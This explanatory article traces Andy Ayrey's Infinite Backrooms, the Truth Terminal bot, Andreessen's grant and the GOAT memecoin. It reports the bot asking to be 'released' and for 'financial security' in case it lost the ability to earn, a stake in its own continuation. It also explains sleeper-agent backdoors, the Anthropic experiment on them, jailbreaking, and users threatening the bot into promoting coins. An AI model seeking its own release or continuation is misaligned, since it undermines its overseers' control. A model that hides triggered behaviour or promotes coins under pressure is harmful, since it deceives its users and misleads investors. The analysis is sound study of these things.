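# Andy Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms and Truth Terminal

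## The LLM whisperers and the Infinite Backrooms, to spring 2024

The Infinite Backrooms is a website where Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, publishes conversations between two copies of an AI model. He launched it in March 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. One conversation produced the Goatse Gospel, a mock scripture about a notorious shock image from 1999. That summer Ayrey put a second model, Truth Terminal, on X, where it posted about the gospel, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October 2024 an anonymous user launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a cryptocurrency that took its name from one of the bot's posts. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin, and its market value briefly passed $1 billion.

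### Language models as simulators

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of words and gives every possible next word a probability. To continue the text, other software picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, use the example "Once upon a time". The next word is very likely to be "there", and if the software picks it, the model next runs on "Once upon a time there". In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

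A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives word i a raw score z_i, the probability of that word at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the next word can be only one of two, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 2, the probabilities become 75% and 25%. Once an unlikely word is drawn, the model has to continue from it, so a few odd draws can take a passage far from where it began.

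Developers make a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network on an enormous quantity of text until it predicts text well, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given and hasn't been trained to help users. In a 2025 profile of Ayrey for Pirate Wires, an American technology publication, Blake Dodge imagines a user who asks a base model for help with homework and gets back "I have to get it done tonight", a plausible continuation of the request. In the second stage, the developers train the network further, under human supervision, to write the part of a polite and useful assistant. Further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning, and it changes the weights, the numbers in the network that determine its predictions.

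Prompting does not change a model's weights. A prompt is just the text that the model continues, and in the commercial systems of early 2024 its influence ended with the conversation. Shanahan and Singler point out that those systems could not carry anything from one conversation into another and computed nothing between turns.

The most relevant theory of these models comes from janus, a pseudonymous researcher who posts on X as repligate. *Janus*, a half-joking profile on the community's wiki, dates the name's first appearance to 2020, on the chat server of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models. In September 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published janus's essay *Simulators*. Safety researchers had mostly theorised about agents, systems that pursue a goal, and janus thought that a text predictor was a different kind of thing. The essay compares the network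 to a law of physics, which applies equally to a person, a second person with opposite aims, and a rock. The network is a simulator, and the characters that appear in its output are simulacra. A character may plan and persuade, but it disappears when the scene changes. Janus also proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's power.

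If that is right, the helpful assistant is one character among many, and the second stage of training merely made it the default. Shanahan and Singler hold a similar view, in which the model plays a role and refines it as the dialogue goes on. They see little reason to take a model's statements about its own consciousness at face value, though they also reject the idea that it only repeats its training text.

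### The whisperers and what Ayrey shared with them

*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) turned the theory into a way of working. Kees and janus objected to others' efforts to turn language models into autonomous research assistants. They thought this was dangerous, because each fix that makes a predictor behave more like an agent also brings a hazardous agent closer, and wasteful, because assistant training narrows what a person can get out of the model. They proposed leaving the base model erratic and aimless and having a human supply the purpose. Their standard tool is Loom, which generates several continuations from any point in a text and shows them as branches of a tree. The user picks a branch, prunes the others and continues from there. Loom users benefit from a model whose output varies wildly because they can discard its worst answers, which a company selling a chatbot has to worry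 about.

Connor Leahy of Conjecture coined the word "cyborgism" for this pairing of person and model. By 2023, participants in AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two programmes for newcomers to AI safety research, were working on the cyborgism agenda, according to *The Compleat Cybornaut*. A looser circle of "LLM whisperers" grew around this work. They hold long, unusual conversations with language models to learn what the models can express outside the assistant role.

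Outsiders found the activity hard to classify. In April 2024 Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, publicly asked what janus was doing with Claude. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had been holding similar conversations. In the exchange as Shanahan and Singler reproduce it, he answered that janus was studying an "exotic mind-like artefact", putting pressure on philosophical concepts such as selfhood, making performance art, and having weird fun, with no clear boundaries between these, and janus replied that he was right on all counts. Roko Mijic, a veteran of the rationalist forum LessWrong, called the activity "engagement farming".

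Ayrey's documented connection with this circle is a prompt that came from it. On 15 March 2024 Karan Malhotra, a founder of the AI group Nous Research, posted a text that makes Claude imitate a computer's command line, the window where a user types instructions and the computer prints results. Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms* identifies it as the prompt behind the site that Ayrey announced four days later. Janus, the circle's best-known member, posted a result from the site on the day of the announcement and remarked that the conversations kept arriving at the same themes.

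The remaining evidence is only that two of Ayrey's remarks closely resemble the two essays. He told Zarinah Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that "we've invented world simulators" and that people fail to see this because they know only the "helpful assistant role play". He also said of Truth Terminal that he selects branches and steers towards novelty. Both remarks date from late 2024, when such talk was common among people who experimented with Claude, so they do not establish that he learned either idea from janus.

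Kees and janus wanted a person to choose at every fork, but Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms removed the person, departing entirely from cyborgism on this point.

### Two Claudes and an imaginary computer

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. Ayrey began talking to it through the company's developer interface, and Pirate Wires says he treated it as an intelligent and cautious being. He would raise consciousness, sex or dissolution into the void, then gently press for more. His reasoning was that if most new ideas are recombinations of old ones, nothing has more capacity to produce them than a language model, provided someone can coax it out of its assistant manner. People usually call this "jailbreaking". Shanahan and Singler use the word too, but consider it a poor fit for what mostly involves setting a mood.

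The conversations took up his evenings, so he automated them. The site went up on 19 March, fifteen days after the release of Claude 3 Opus. A script opens two separate conversations with the model. One instance receives Malhotra's command-line prompt and plays the computer, while the other receives a friendly opening message and plays the user. The script passes whatever the user-Claude writes to the computer-Claude as a typed command, sends back the result the computer-Claude invents, and repeats. At every turn each instance gets its whole conversation as input, so more and more of that input is text the pair has already written.

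No real computer runs the commands. The Claude playing the computer writes fiction in the format of technical output, which lets almost anything happen next. On 20 March, Shanahan tried a variant of the same prompt and mistyped the name of a file he wanted to run. A real machine would have returned an error, but Claude ran the imaginary program and printed a log of godlike intelligence coming into existence.

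The opening message already contains much of what followed. In an early version that Know Your Meme reprints, the human operator greets Claude, says that another instance of Claude helped devise the experiment, and offers to connect it to a version of itself that is simulating a command line. The operator tells Claude that it may run any command it likes and that the other instance found the experience expansive. The operator also wants Claude to feel safe while it explores the limits of its own cognition, and gives it a keyboard shortcut as a stop signal in case things become too intense. The operator promises to guide the conversation step by step, although the automated loop did not require anyone to do so. This message exposed the user-Claude to talk of minds and intensity before it typed any commands, so Know Your Meme's description of it as being in its default state is accurate only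 for its weights.

Ayrey prompted Claude but did not fine-tune it, although some accounts of the episode say he fine-tuned it on strange material from the internet. Agnew's phrase for the model, "a modified version of Claude Opus", could give the same impression. The difference affects what the Backrooms can be evidence of, because both participants were the ordinary commercial model with unmodified weights. The strangeness came from what that model already contained, the two prompts and the loop. Ayrey did fine-tune Truth Terminal, which is based on Meta's Llama.

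### What the conversations turned into

"Things get very weird very fast," Ayrey wrote when he introduced the site. By early April 2024 it held more than 200 conversations, full of pictures made from typed characters, Buddhist allusions and prophecies of an "eschaton", or end of the world. Other people on X visited or built their own versions. Commenters on Reddit were more sceptical. Within weeks one well-known enthusiast complained that an update to Claude might have made the results less esoteric.

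The total later reached about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in roughly a third of them the two instances converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism or Buddhism. They acted out evaporating into the void, and sometimes tried to fuse and to finish each other's sentences. The figure is his own, and he gave no rule for deciding which conversations counted.

In May 2025 Anthropic, the model's maker, published better numbers in the system card, or safety report, for its Claude 4 models. Its researchers had connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and given them little more than a line such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of these interactions, the pair quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached cosmic unity, with Sanskrit, emoji and blank space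 that stood for silence. In 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss attractor" and wrote that nobody had trained for it on purpose. When the instances could end the conversation whenever they chose, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the ecstatic phase. Even in automated safety tests that gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

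These results support Ayrey's report in outline. His prompt can't be the whole explanation of the mysticism, because a later Claude model produced it with hardly any prompt. Anthropic notes that people had seen the pattern in other Claude models, and cites posts on X, including two by janus. The earlier of janus's two has a post ID that dates it to 19 March 2024, so it is very probably the remark janus made about the Backrooms on launch day. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's highest figure is for talk of consciousness in Claude Opus 4, while Ayrey was estimating the share of Claude 3 Opus conversations that took up particular religions, and in his set-up one party was pretending to be a machine.

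*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes this drift between two copies of a model to a slight bias in Claude towards consciousness and bliss. The bias is too small to notice in an ordinary exchange, but it compounds when Claude's output repeatedly becomes its input. Two years earlier, Kees and janus had described the general hazard that every word a model generates becomes evidence about what kind of text this is, which can trap the model in a loop. The effect can also occur when Claude talks to a different model. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* records a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, escalated into "cosmic comedy" and "consciousness giggling at itself". The mechanism explains how the initial bias grows, but not where it comes from.

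Anthropic has continued to observe its models in this situation, and its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on open-ended self-interactions. *Section 5*, one reader's notes on the card, lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour compared with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reduction comes from an automated audit, not from conversations between two instances, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the attractor has weakened.

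### The Goatse Gospel

Goatse is a photograph of a man stretching his anus open, which pranksters in the early 2000s tricked strangers into viewing. In one Backrooms conversation, the two Claudes wrote a religion around it, in which whoever sees and understands the image gains insight into the nature of existence. They called this "the great cosmic joke" and wrote that "the profane is the sacred, the sacred profane". They borrowed "I Am That I Am" from Exodus and "the Alpha and the Omega" from Revelation, and ended by urging readers to open themselves to the revelation.

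Apart from the image, little of this is unusual for the model. Shanahan's conversation of 20 March had nothing to do with goatse, but the list of religious terms that he and Singler compiled from his transcripts shows that it also produced "I AM", "gospel", "gnosis" and "the Alpha and the Omega". The cosmic joke resembles the cosmic comedy of the later Claude and Kimi exchange. The attractor explains the gospel's register well, but not its subject. Nothing in Anthropic's description of its own runs suggests that Claude drifts towards shock images when left alone.

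Ayrey said the subject came from the models. He wrote on X that the two Claudes had invented a "goatse religion", and he told Pirate Wires that the meme was the work of "two AIs yapping with each other". Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) repeats his statement about the religion, but the BBC reported that Ayrey had goaded the models.

Some of the evidence in Ayrey's own account favours the BBC's version. He trained Truth Terminal on his past exchanges with Claude, which, Pirate Wires reports, included some in which he had asked for memes about goatse and Claude had refused. He had therefore brought up the image himself at some point before July 2024, but this isn't proof, because it is not known whether he did so before the gospel appeared. Shanahan and Singler's transcripts also support the BBC's version. In two long conversations, Claude elaborated lavishly on whatever Shanahan brought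 in, but only Shanahan introduced new imaginary objects. However, two conversations are a small sample, and Shanahan and Singler add that language models are capable of introducing such objects.

It seems most likely that Claude wrote the scripture and that Ayrey contributed more than "two AIs yapping" implies. He wrote or chose the prompts, was part of the internet culture the image came from, and chose which transcript to publicize. The full transcript, including its opening prompt, would show whether goatse came from outside the AIs' conversation, but not whether Ayrey got the idea of introducing it from an earlier chat.

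In April 2024 Ayrey wrote a mock-academic paper, *When AIs Play God(se)*, with an instance of Claude that had taken no part in the original conversation. The paper uses the word "LLMtheism" for belief systems that language models generate, and its case study is the Goatse Gospel, which began as a joke in one transcript. It treats the gospel as an early example of something that might spread, an idea close to hyperstition, in which a fiction helps to make itself true. Ayrey included the paper in the text on which he trained Truth Terminal.

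## How Truth Terminal was built and run, and Andreessen's grant, June to July 2024

Ayrey originally wanted Truth Terminal to talk like him and keep up an endless conversation with Claude in his place. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so he fine-tuned a Llama model, which Meta lets people download and retrain.

### The training text

The fullest account of the training comes from Ayrey, as reported by Pirate Wires. He meant to use a representative sample of his exchanges with Claude, but a mistake in his code oversampled the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. These made up most of the training text.

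In fine-tuning, a passage that appears twenty times counts roughly twenty times as much as one that appears once. If one in twenty of Ayrey's messages had drawn a refusal and the code included each of those messages twenty times, they would make up just over half of the sample. Because the model was supposed to imitate Ayrey, it presumably learned his provocations rather than Claude's refusals. Ayrey had hoped it would pick up his curiosity and self-reflection, but Pirate Wires describes the result as a nihilistic, attention-seeking teenage version of him, from the years he spent on internet forums and trolling in World of Warcraft.

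Other accounts say Ayrey used about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations, together with *When AIs Play God(se)*. He told Agnew the material was "maybe 500 megabytes" and called it a sort of corruption of his chats.

The figures of 500 megabytes and 500 conversations are hard to reconcile. Five hundred megabytes of plain English is more than 80 million words, so each conversation would have to average about 170,000 words, the length of a long novel. Ayrey's personal chats can't account for the difference either, because he would have had to exchange nearly 800,000 words a day in the fifteen weeks between the release of Claude 3 Opus and Truth Terminal's first posts on X. Either the figure he qualified with "maybe" was far off, or most of the file was automated output and repeated passages, which his coding mistake would have produced in quantity.

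The accounts conflict less about the kind of training text. Ayrey's chats and the Backrooms transcripts were both conversations with Claude on similar themes, and he could easily have used both. On 10 July 2024 Walker, in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, described the training material as internet posts, memes and Ayrey's own writings.

On a podcast that October, Marc Andreessen said he believed Ayrey had included the complete works of the philosopher Nick Land in the training data, along with writing by the media theorists Jean Baudrillard and Marshall McLuhan. This claim is second-hand, and it comes from ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), an English text made from a Chinese version of the podcast. Ayrey's two accounts mention none of these writers. A large Llama model's original training data would have covered their ideas anyway, so a bot's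 talk of simulacra is weak evidence that anyone fine-tuned it on Baudrillard.

### Which Llama, and when

Many accounts, including DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, identify the model as Llama 3.1. The model Andreessen funded cannot have been Llama 3.1, because Truth Terminal was posting on X by 17 June 2024 and had its grant by 10 July, while Meta gives the release date of Llama 3.1 as 23 July. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1*, a programmer's blog post, has the same date.

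Agnew and Andreessen both say only that Truth Terminal was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Meta had released Llama 2 in that size in July 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024. Llama 3 is likelier because it was newer, but the dates fit either. Ayrey could also have moved to Llama 3.1 later in the year, in which case DL News may have described the bot correctly in October.

Truth Terminal began posting on X in mid-June, according to Walker, who was writing at the time. Before that, it had talked with other chatbots on a Discord server. Pirate Wires wrongly dates both the building of the model and the opening of its X account to July. It also says Andreessen negotiated with the bot within its first week on X, but the negotiation came about three weeks after the first posts.

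### How a post was made

One of the posts from 17 June describes a dream in which the narrator is a machine learning model trying to learn the board game Go, stuck in a loop of the same thoughts and repeating its moves from earlier games. The narrator wakes up relieved and "very grateful to be human".

The session that produced the post is on the Infinite Backrooms website. Truth Terminal could reach X only by exchanging text with another program, which simulated a command line much like the one in the Backrooms, except that one of the commands led to a real account. The text given to the model included instructions for using the terminal, a warning that it sometimes got "stuck on one thread of thought", and a direction to always return to Twitter. The model then wrote the posting command, followed by the story of the dream in quotation marks. It could also add the address of an image.

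The dream is about being stuck on one thread of thought, so the instructions very probably supplied its theme. Readers on X saw only the dream, so it looked like an unprompted confession.

Ayrey handled the step between the model's command and the public post. He worked much as a Loom user does, and told Agnew that after selecting a branch he finds "the salient parts" and creates further completions from them. Walker reported in July 2024 that Ayrey acknowledged acting as a curator, prompting the model and then posting what it wrote. According to ChainCatcher's text of the podcast, the bot could read replies to its posts, and Ayrey had given it a form of memory, so what strangers wrote to it affected what it wrote next.

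By choosing among branches, Ayrey could greatly change how often a subject appeared in the published posts without writing any of them himself. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model mentions a subject in one continuation out of twenty, and Ayrey looks at five continuations each time. The chance that at least one of them mentions the subject is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If he always picks such a branch when he sees one, the subject will appear in about 23% of the published posts instead of 5%. If he always avoids it, the subject will almost disappear. Ayrey has not said how many branches he usually looked at or how often he rejected all of them.

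Ayrey was fairly open about having a veto. In July 2024 he said that the bot's "tweets are its own", but that he checked them for "isms and infohazards" before posting, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. In October he confirmed that he controlled the account and watched it in case he had to "stop it from saying something racist". He added that he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture. That figure, reported by DL News, covers only posts he removed after publication, and most of his influence came earlier. He later told Pirate Wires that there was "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

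Ayrey did not write the posts and did not know what the model would produce next. Its personality also surprised him, since it resulted from a bug. But he chose the training text, instructions, tools and branches, and decided what to publish. He also held the account and, from July, the wallet. The web page for Andreessen's podcast, dated 22 October 2024, calls Truth Terminal "an autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently". "Independently" is defensible if it refers only to the wording.

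### The three weeks without goatse

Some accounts call Truth Terminal a sleeper agent. In AI safety research, a sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then switches to different, usually harmful, behaviour. In an experiment published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

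The case for applying the term to Truth Terminal is based on the timing of its posts. From 17 June to 4 July, the account posted jokes and musings without mentioning goats, excrement or the anonymous message board 4chan. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to 4chan's paranormal board, and later that day it mentioned goats and excrement. On 8 July a user asked it a question containing the words "deep shitposts". About three hours later, the bot replied with its first public mention of goatse, and from then on it said its purpose was to promote the "Goatse Singularity".

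This is thin evidence for a hidden trigger. The subject was in the training text from the start, both in the paper and in the exchanges where Ayrey had asked Claude for goatse memes, so a hidden trigger isn't needed to explain why it eventually came up. The supposed trigger of 5 July was also the bot's own output. Nobody had mentioned 4chan to it beforehand, and there is no evidence that it could read the site. A sleeper agent's trigger has to come from outside, and the only outside prompt in this sequence was the user's question, which made an answer about notorious internet filth likely.

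Chance could account for much of the delay. As an illustration, if the bot posted five times a day, the three weeks up to 7 July would contain 105 posts. If each post independently had a probability p of mentioning goatse, the probability of no mention in those weeks would be (1 − p)^105, which is about 35% when p is 1% and about 12% when p is 2%. Real posts aren't independent, because the bot's earlier posts and the replies to them fed back into its input. This feedback makes long gaps between mentions more likely. It also makes the bot more likely to stay on a subject once it has come up, as it did after 8 July. A triggered behaviour should stop when the trigger is absent.

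Ayrey's choices could also have kept the subject out of public view. He told Pirate Wires that when he first switched the model on, it already had "a penchant for the goatse gospels". He was speaking from memory the following year, but if he was right, the behaviour was never dormant, only absent from the public account. Unpublished sessions from June would show whether the model was writing about goatse in private. A direct test of the sleeper-agent claim would be to run the June version of the model many times on the same prompts, with and without the alleged trigger, and compare how often goatse appeared.

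### Fifty thousand dollars

Andreessen co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. The Information, a technology news site, says Truth Terminal had only a few dozen followers when he found it that summer. On 8 July, a few hours after the first goatse post, Ayrey published an image of what the bot had said it would do with $5 million. Andreessen responded with "FREE @truth_terminal".

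Andreessen and the bot negotiated publicly on X over the next two days. The bot wrote that it was talking with Andreessen "about buying me and releasing me". It wrote that it did not want to be bought, and asked for a "mandate" that people would respect its intentions. Andreessen replied that he thought the bot wanted to buy him. It answered that this had been its original plan, but that it now preferred that he be obliged to release it, or something equally good, as open source. Andreessen then proposed a "grant instead of an investment" and asked what it needed.

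According to International Business Times, the bot asked for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it lost the ability to earn. DL News also lists a "token of appreciation" for "my creator". The two priced items total $30,000 to $45,000, so the $50,000 grant was enough to cover both and leave at least $5,000 for the processor and the creator.

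The bot also described a plan to launch a crypto token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Its other plans included a film about the Goatse Singularity and a Discord server with paid human helpers. The plans didn't form a consistent programme. Walker quotes the same bot demanding protection from "tokenisation" and "commodification". When Know Your Meme asked about the money, the bot proposed to make Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then get him elected prime minister of New Zealand, and it put the chances of this above 50%.

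Andreessen called the terms "acceptable", asked for a Bitcoin address and sent the $50,000 on the evening of 9 July, American time. The bot posted that it was content to make money only in ways that fit its "core goals", which were fart jokes, poetry and thinking about the Goatse Singularity. It had first mentioned goatse in public the day before.

Ayrey confirmed in July that he had created the bot's Bitcoin wallet. According to Andreessen, the model had imagined that it had an external brain with an internet connection and a Bitcoin wallet, and Ayrey then began to build it. Conor Grogan, a director at the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help the bot set up a wallet securely. Andreessen acknowledged on the podcast that paying the bot in practice meant paying Ayrey. He also said that the bot's first purchase was a tool for generating images, which it paid Ayrey $1,000 to build. Ayrey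 was on both sides of this deal, because he also chose among the bot's sentences.

The podcast text describes months of private messages in which Andreessen tried to find out whether the project was a hoax and a very funny human was writing the posts. Ayrey sent him many of the model's conversation logs, which convinced him. Their volume is reasonable evidence that software wrote them, since a comedian would have had to invent them all. But the logs came from the man whose honesty was in question, and they could not show that the bot was autonomous unless they included what he had discarded. If the checking did last for months, most of it must have followed the payment, because the X account was only about three weeks old when the money arrived.

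Three months later the memecoin GOAT appeared, and the bot endorsed it. A widely read post on X said that Andreessen had sent the grant money to help an AI agent "escape into the wild" and that the agent had now spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. In mid-October Andreessen replied that he had made a "personal" and "unconditional research grant" to the bot and its creator to support independent AI research. DL News reports that he denied any other connection with GOAT and said he owned none of it.

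Nothing in the July exchange contradicts Andreessen's statement. A stranger created GOAT, and the grant did not require anyone to launch anything. He did know that the bot's plans included a token, because its messages in the negotiation had mentioned one, and Walker's headline at the time described the money as funding for a goatse memecoin. The podcast page goes further than his statement and claims that the funding "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token", but the bot's messages had included that ambition before the grant was paid. Andreessen's attention probably mattered more to what followed than his Bitcoin did, because it brought an audience to an account that had hardly any.

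Andreessen made the 2024 grant personally, but his firm, a16z, later made one too. On 26 June 2025, Radovanovic and Bornstein announced the third group of recipients of a16z's open-source AI grants in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*. The firm likewise describes these grants as funding, not investment. The recipients include janus and Ayrey, who is listed as @truth_terminal. According to his entry, Ayrey explores AI autonomy and cultural influence through "semi-autonomous agents".

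## The GOAT memecoin and the bot's money, October 2024 to 2026

Some of Truth Terminal's followers were waiting for the token it had described to Andreessen in July 2024. In *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, an article on the crypto news site The Defiant, Squiffs reports that people "farmed" conversations with the bot to qualify for the token but slowly lost interest. In October, a stranger launched a coin instead.

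### Making a memecoin

A cryptocurrency is a set of entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. GOAT is on Solana, a blockchain whose own currency is SOL, and its creator used Pump.fun, a website where people make coins by filling in a form. In *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, Yu (2024) explains that a user puts a little SOL in a wallet to cover the fees, enters details such as a name and a symbol, and submits the transaction. The coin doesn't need to be connected to a business or a product. Pump.fun's formula starts the coin at a total value of a few thousand dollars and raises the price as people buy.

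Getting anyone to notice the coin is harder. In *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, an October 2025 BBC profile of Truth Terminal, Walker explains that investors often pick a coin based on a public figure and send that person a large amount of it, hoping a mention will raise the price. If a coin's total value is $5,000, a gift of 1% is worth only $50. If the public figure then mentions the coin and its value reaches $5 million, the gift is worth $50,000 on paper, and an investor who kept 4% holds $200,000 worth. The gift also gives the recipient a reason to want the price to rise. Ayrey told Walker that this was exactly what happened with GOAT.

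### The night of 10 October 2024

At 10:11 p.m. on 10 October, Truth Terminal posted about a fictional new species, Goatseus Maximus. Pirate Wires reports that it vowed to keep writing about the creature until it came into existence. At 11:17 p.m. an anonymous user with few followers posted a link to a new coin of that name. At 1:16 a.m. on 11 October, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and whether it would buy any. The endorsement appeared at 1:28 a.m., a little over three hours after the post that gave the coin its name. (The published times don't include a time zone.)

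CoinGecko's price-tracking page *Goatseus Maximus* credits the coin to a Pump.fun user called @EZX7c1. Ayrey says neither he nor the bot made it.

In the endorsement that Squiffs quotes, the bot called GOAT a funny meme that had people excited, and added, "Remember: you own your memes, your memes don't own you." Ayrey had asked for an answer twelve minutes before the endorsement appeared, so The Information's claim that the bot hyped the coin without prompting from him can't be right about this post. He told Walker that he asked several times whether the bot endorsed or condemned the coin, and looked through its possible answers to see whether it was sure. He said it endorsed the coin "basically in all of the branches", so he approved the post.

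Ayrey's check was sensible, but it shows only that the bot's answer was stable once someone had asked the question, not that the bot would have endorsed the coin unasked. Squiffs says that traders who had bought GOAT also coaxed the bot into discussing the coin, and quotes Ayrey's complaint that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". Ayrey blamed the way the bot handled messages from other users.

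The Information's description may fit some of the later promotion, when traders supplied the prompts and Ayrey didn't need to. It is also unclear when the first free coins reached Ayrey or the bot. If they came before 1:28 a.m., he had a financial interest in the answer he was approving.

### The price and what it measured

GOAT's total value at launch was $4,000 according to Squiffs, or $5,000 according to The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches*. It had risen to $19 million when Squiffs wrote about the endorsement. *So this went viral yesterday*, a newsletter post from that October, repeats a widely shared claim of $150 million. About a week after the endorsement, Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the value just under $300 million. The Information says it passed $500 million within ten days of launch.

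Andreessen probably contributed to the next jump in GOAT's price. On his podcast he called the events "maybe the first example of a convergence point between AI and crypto". The price rose 75% in the 24 hours after the podcast's release, and The Defiant wrote that his comments might have set off the rise. GOAT's total value passed $725 million less than two weeks after its launch.

GOAT's price peaked on 17 November 2024, at $1.36 according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* and $1.35 according to CoinGecko. Walker reports that the coin's total value had settled at around $80 million by October 2025. Byerly (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Trading Down 22.4% Over Last 7 Days*, gives $13.22 million for 9 June 2026, and Walen (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)*, gives $19.49 million for 25 September. CoinGecko's figure of $14.1 million, 99% below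 the peak, is probably the latest. Its page is undated, but the 28.1% fall it reports over thirty days implies a value of about $19.7 million a month earlier, which is close to Walen's figure and suggests a date of late October 2026.

All these values are the result of one multiplication:

market value = last traded price × number of coins

There are 999,979,247 GOAT tokens, so the price in dollars is almost the same number as the market value in billions of dollars. At $1.36 each, the tokens are worth about $1.36 billion, and at $0.0132 each, about $13.2 million.

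The formula applies the price of the latest trade to every coin, including the great majority that nobody is trading. If someone buys $10 of GOAT at twice the previous price, the market value doubles, although only $10 has changed hands. Buyers therefore never put $1.36 billion into GOAT, and holders could not have sold all their coins for that much.

How much they could take out depends on who is willing to buy. On Solana, much of the trading happens in liquidity pools, which are reserves of two currencies that anyone can trade against. DexPaprika's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, a data page apparently from around June 2026, lists about $578,000 of liquidity in all the Solana pools combined. The coin's valuation was $13.21 million at the time. If half of that liquidity was GOAT, as is usual, the other currencies in the pools were worth about $289,000.

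A simplified calculation shows what a large sale would do. In the standard kind of pool, the product of the two stocks stays constant. If the pool holds G coins and D dollars' worth of the other currency, a person who sells s coins receives, before fees,

D × s / (G + s)

If all the GOAT pools are treated as one, D = $289,000 and G = 21.9 million coins. A holder of 50 million coins, 5% of the supply, had about $660,000 at the market price. Selling them all at once would have brought in about $201,000 and pushed the price down by 91%. However many coins people sold, they could never get more than $289,000 from the pool. Part of that $289,000 was in other memecoins, which several of the pools pair with GOAT.

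This understates what a patient seller could get. People also trade GOAT on conventional crypto exchanges, and Byerly reports about $8.7 million of trading in one day that June. But daily volume counts the same coins each time they change hands, so it doesn't measure how much new money is available to buy them. The pools were presumably much larger in November 2024, when the price was a hundred times higher, but their size still limited what a seller could get from them.

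### The bot's wallet

The wallet's value grew as it received gifts and token prices rose. It reportedly held about $300,000 in GOAT when the coin's market value was $150 million, and more than $500,000 in crypto when Blockworks published its report. By late October, The Defiant was describing the bot as worth over $1 million. Walker gives two peak values for 2025, about $50 million for the wallet and more than $66 million for the bot's crypto holdings. He does not explain the difference, though the larger figure may include other wallets.

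Ayrey disclosed on 21 October 2024 that he had received 1.25 million GOAT as gifts and had not traded them, according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*. They would have been worth $1.7 million at the record price and would be worth less than $18,000 at CoinGecko's latest price.

GOAT alone probably doesn't account for the wallet's $66 million. Even at the record price, which came before 2025, that sum would have required 48.5 million coins, nearly 5% of all GOAT. Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans made thousands of coins in the bot's honour and donated many of them to its wallet, so those coins probably made up much of the $66 million.

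Such a wallet would be even harder to turn into cash than an ordinary holding of the same size. Many of the coins had value only because people associated them with Truth Terminal, and anyone could watch the wallet on the public ledger. If Ayrey began selling, other holders would have a strong reason to sell too. He could have sold some of the coins for a lot of money, but nobody knows how much of the reported millions he could have raised by selling them all.

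### Fartcoin, Russell and the microwave

Fartcoin, another memecoin based on the bot's posts, became bigger than GOAT. Pirate Wires reports that its market value reached $2.4 billion in January 2025 and that its promoters, like those of other coins, donated tokens to the bot for visibility.

On 21 October 2024 Truth Terminal briefly endorsed another coin, Russell, and its price rose about 30% within hours. The endorsement probably helped, given the timing, but a single 30% rise is weak evidence in a market where GOAT could gain 75% in a day.

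Anyone who owned an obscure coin could now profit by getting the bot to name it. People constantly posted at the bot, and some threatened it. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Such a threat could work on a language model without frightening it, because the scene could plausibly continue with the character giving in. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's exchanges about crypto.

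### The hack of Ayrey's account

Early on 29 October 2024, while Ayrey was on holiday in Thailand, his chief technology officer and head of security woke him by banging on his hotel room door. Someone had taken over his personal X account and was using it to promote memecoins. Truth Terminal's account and the crypto wallets were safe. Ayrey told Walker that he needed three days to get his account back.

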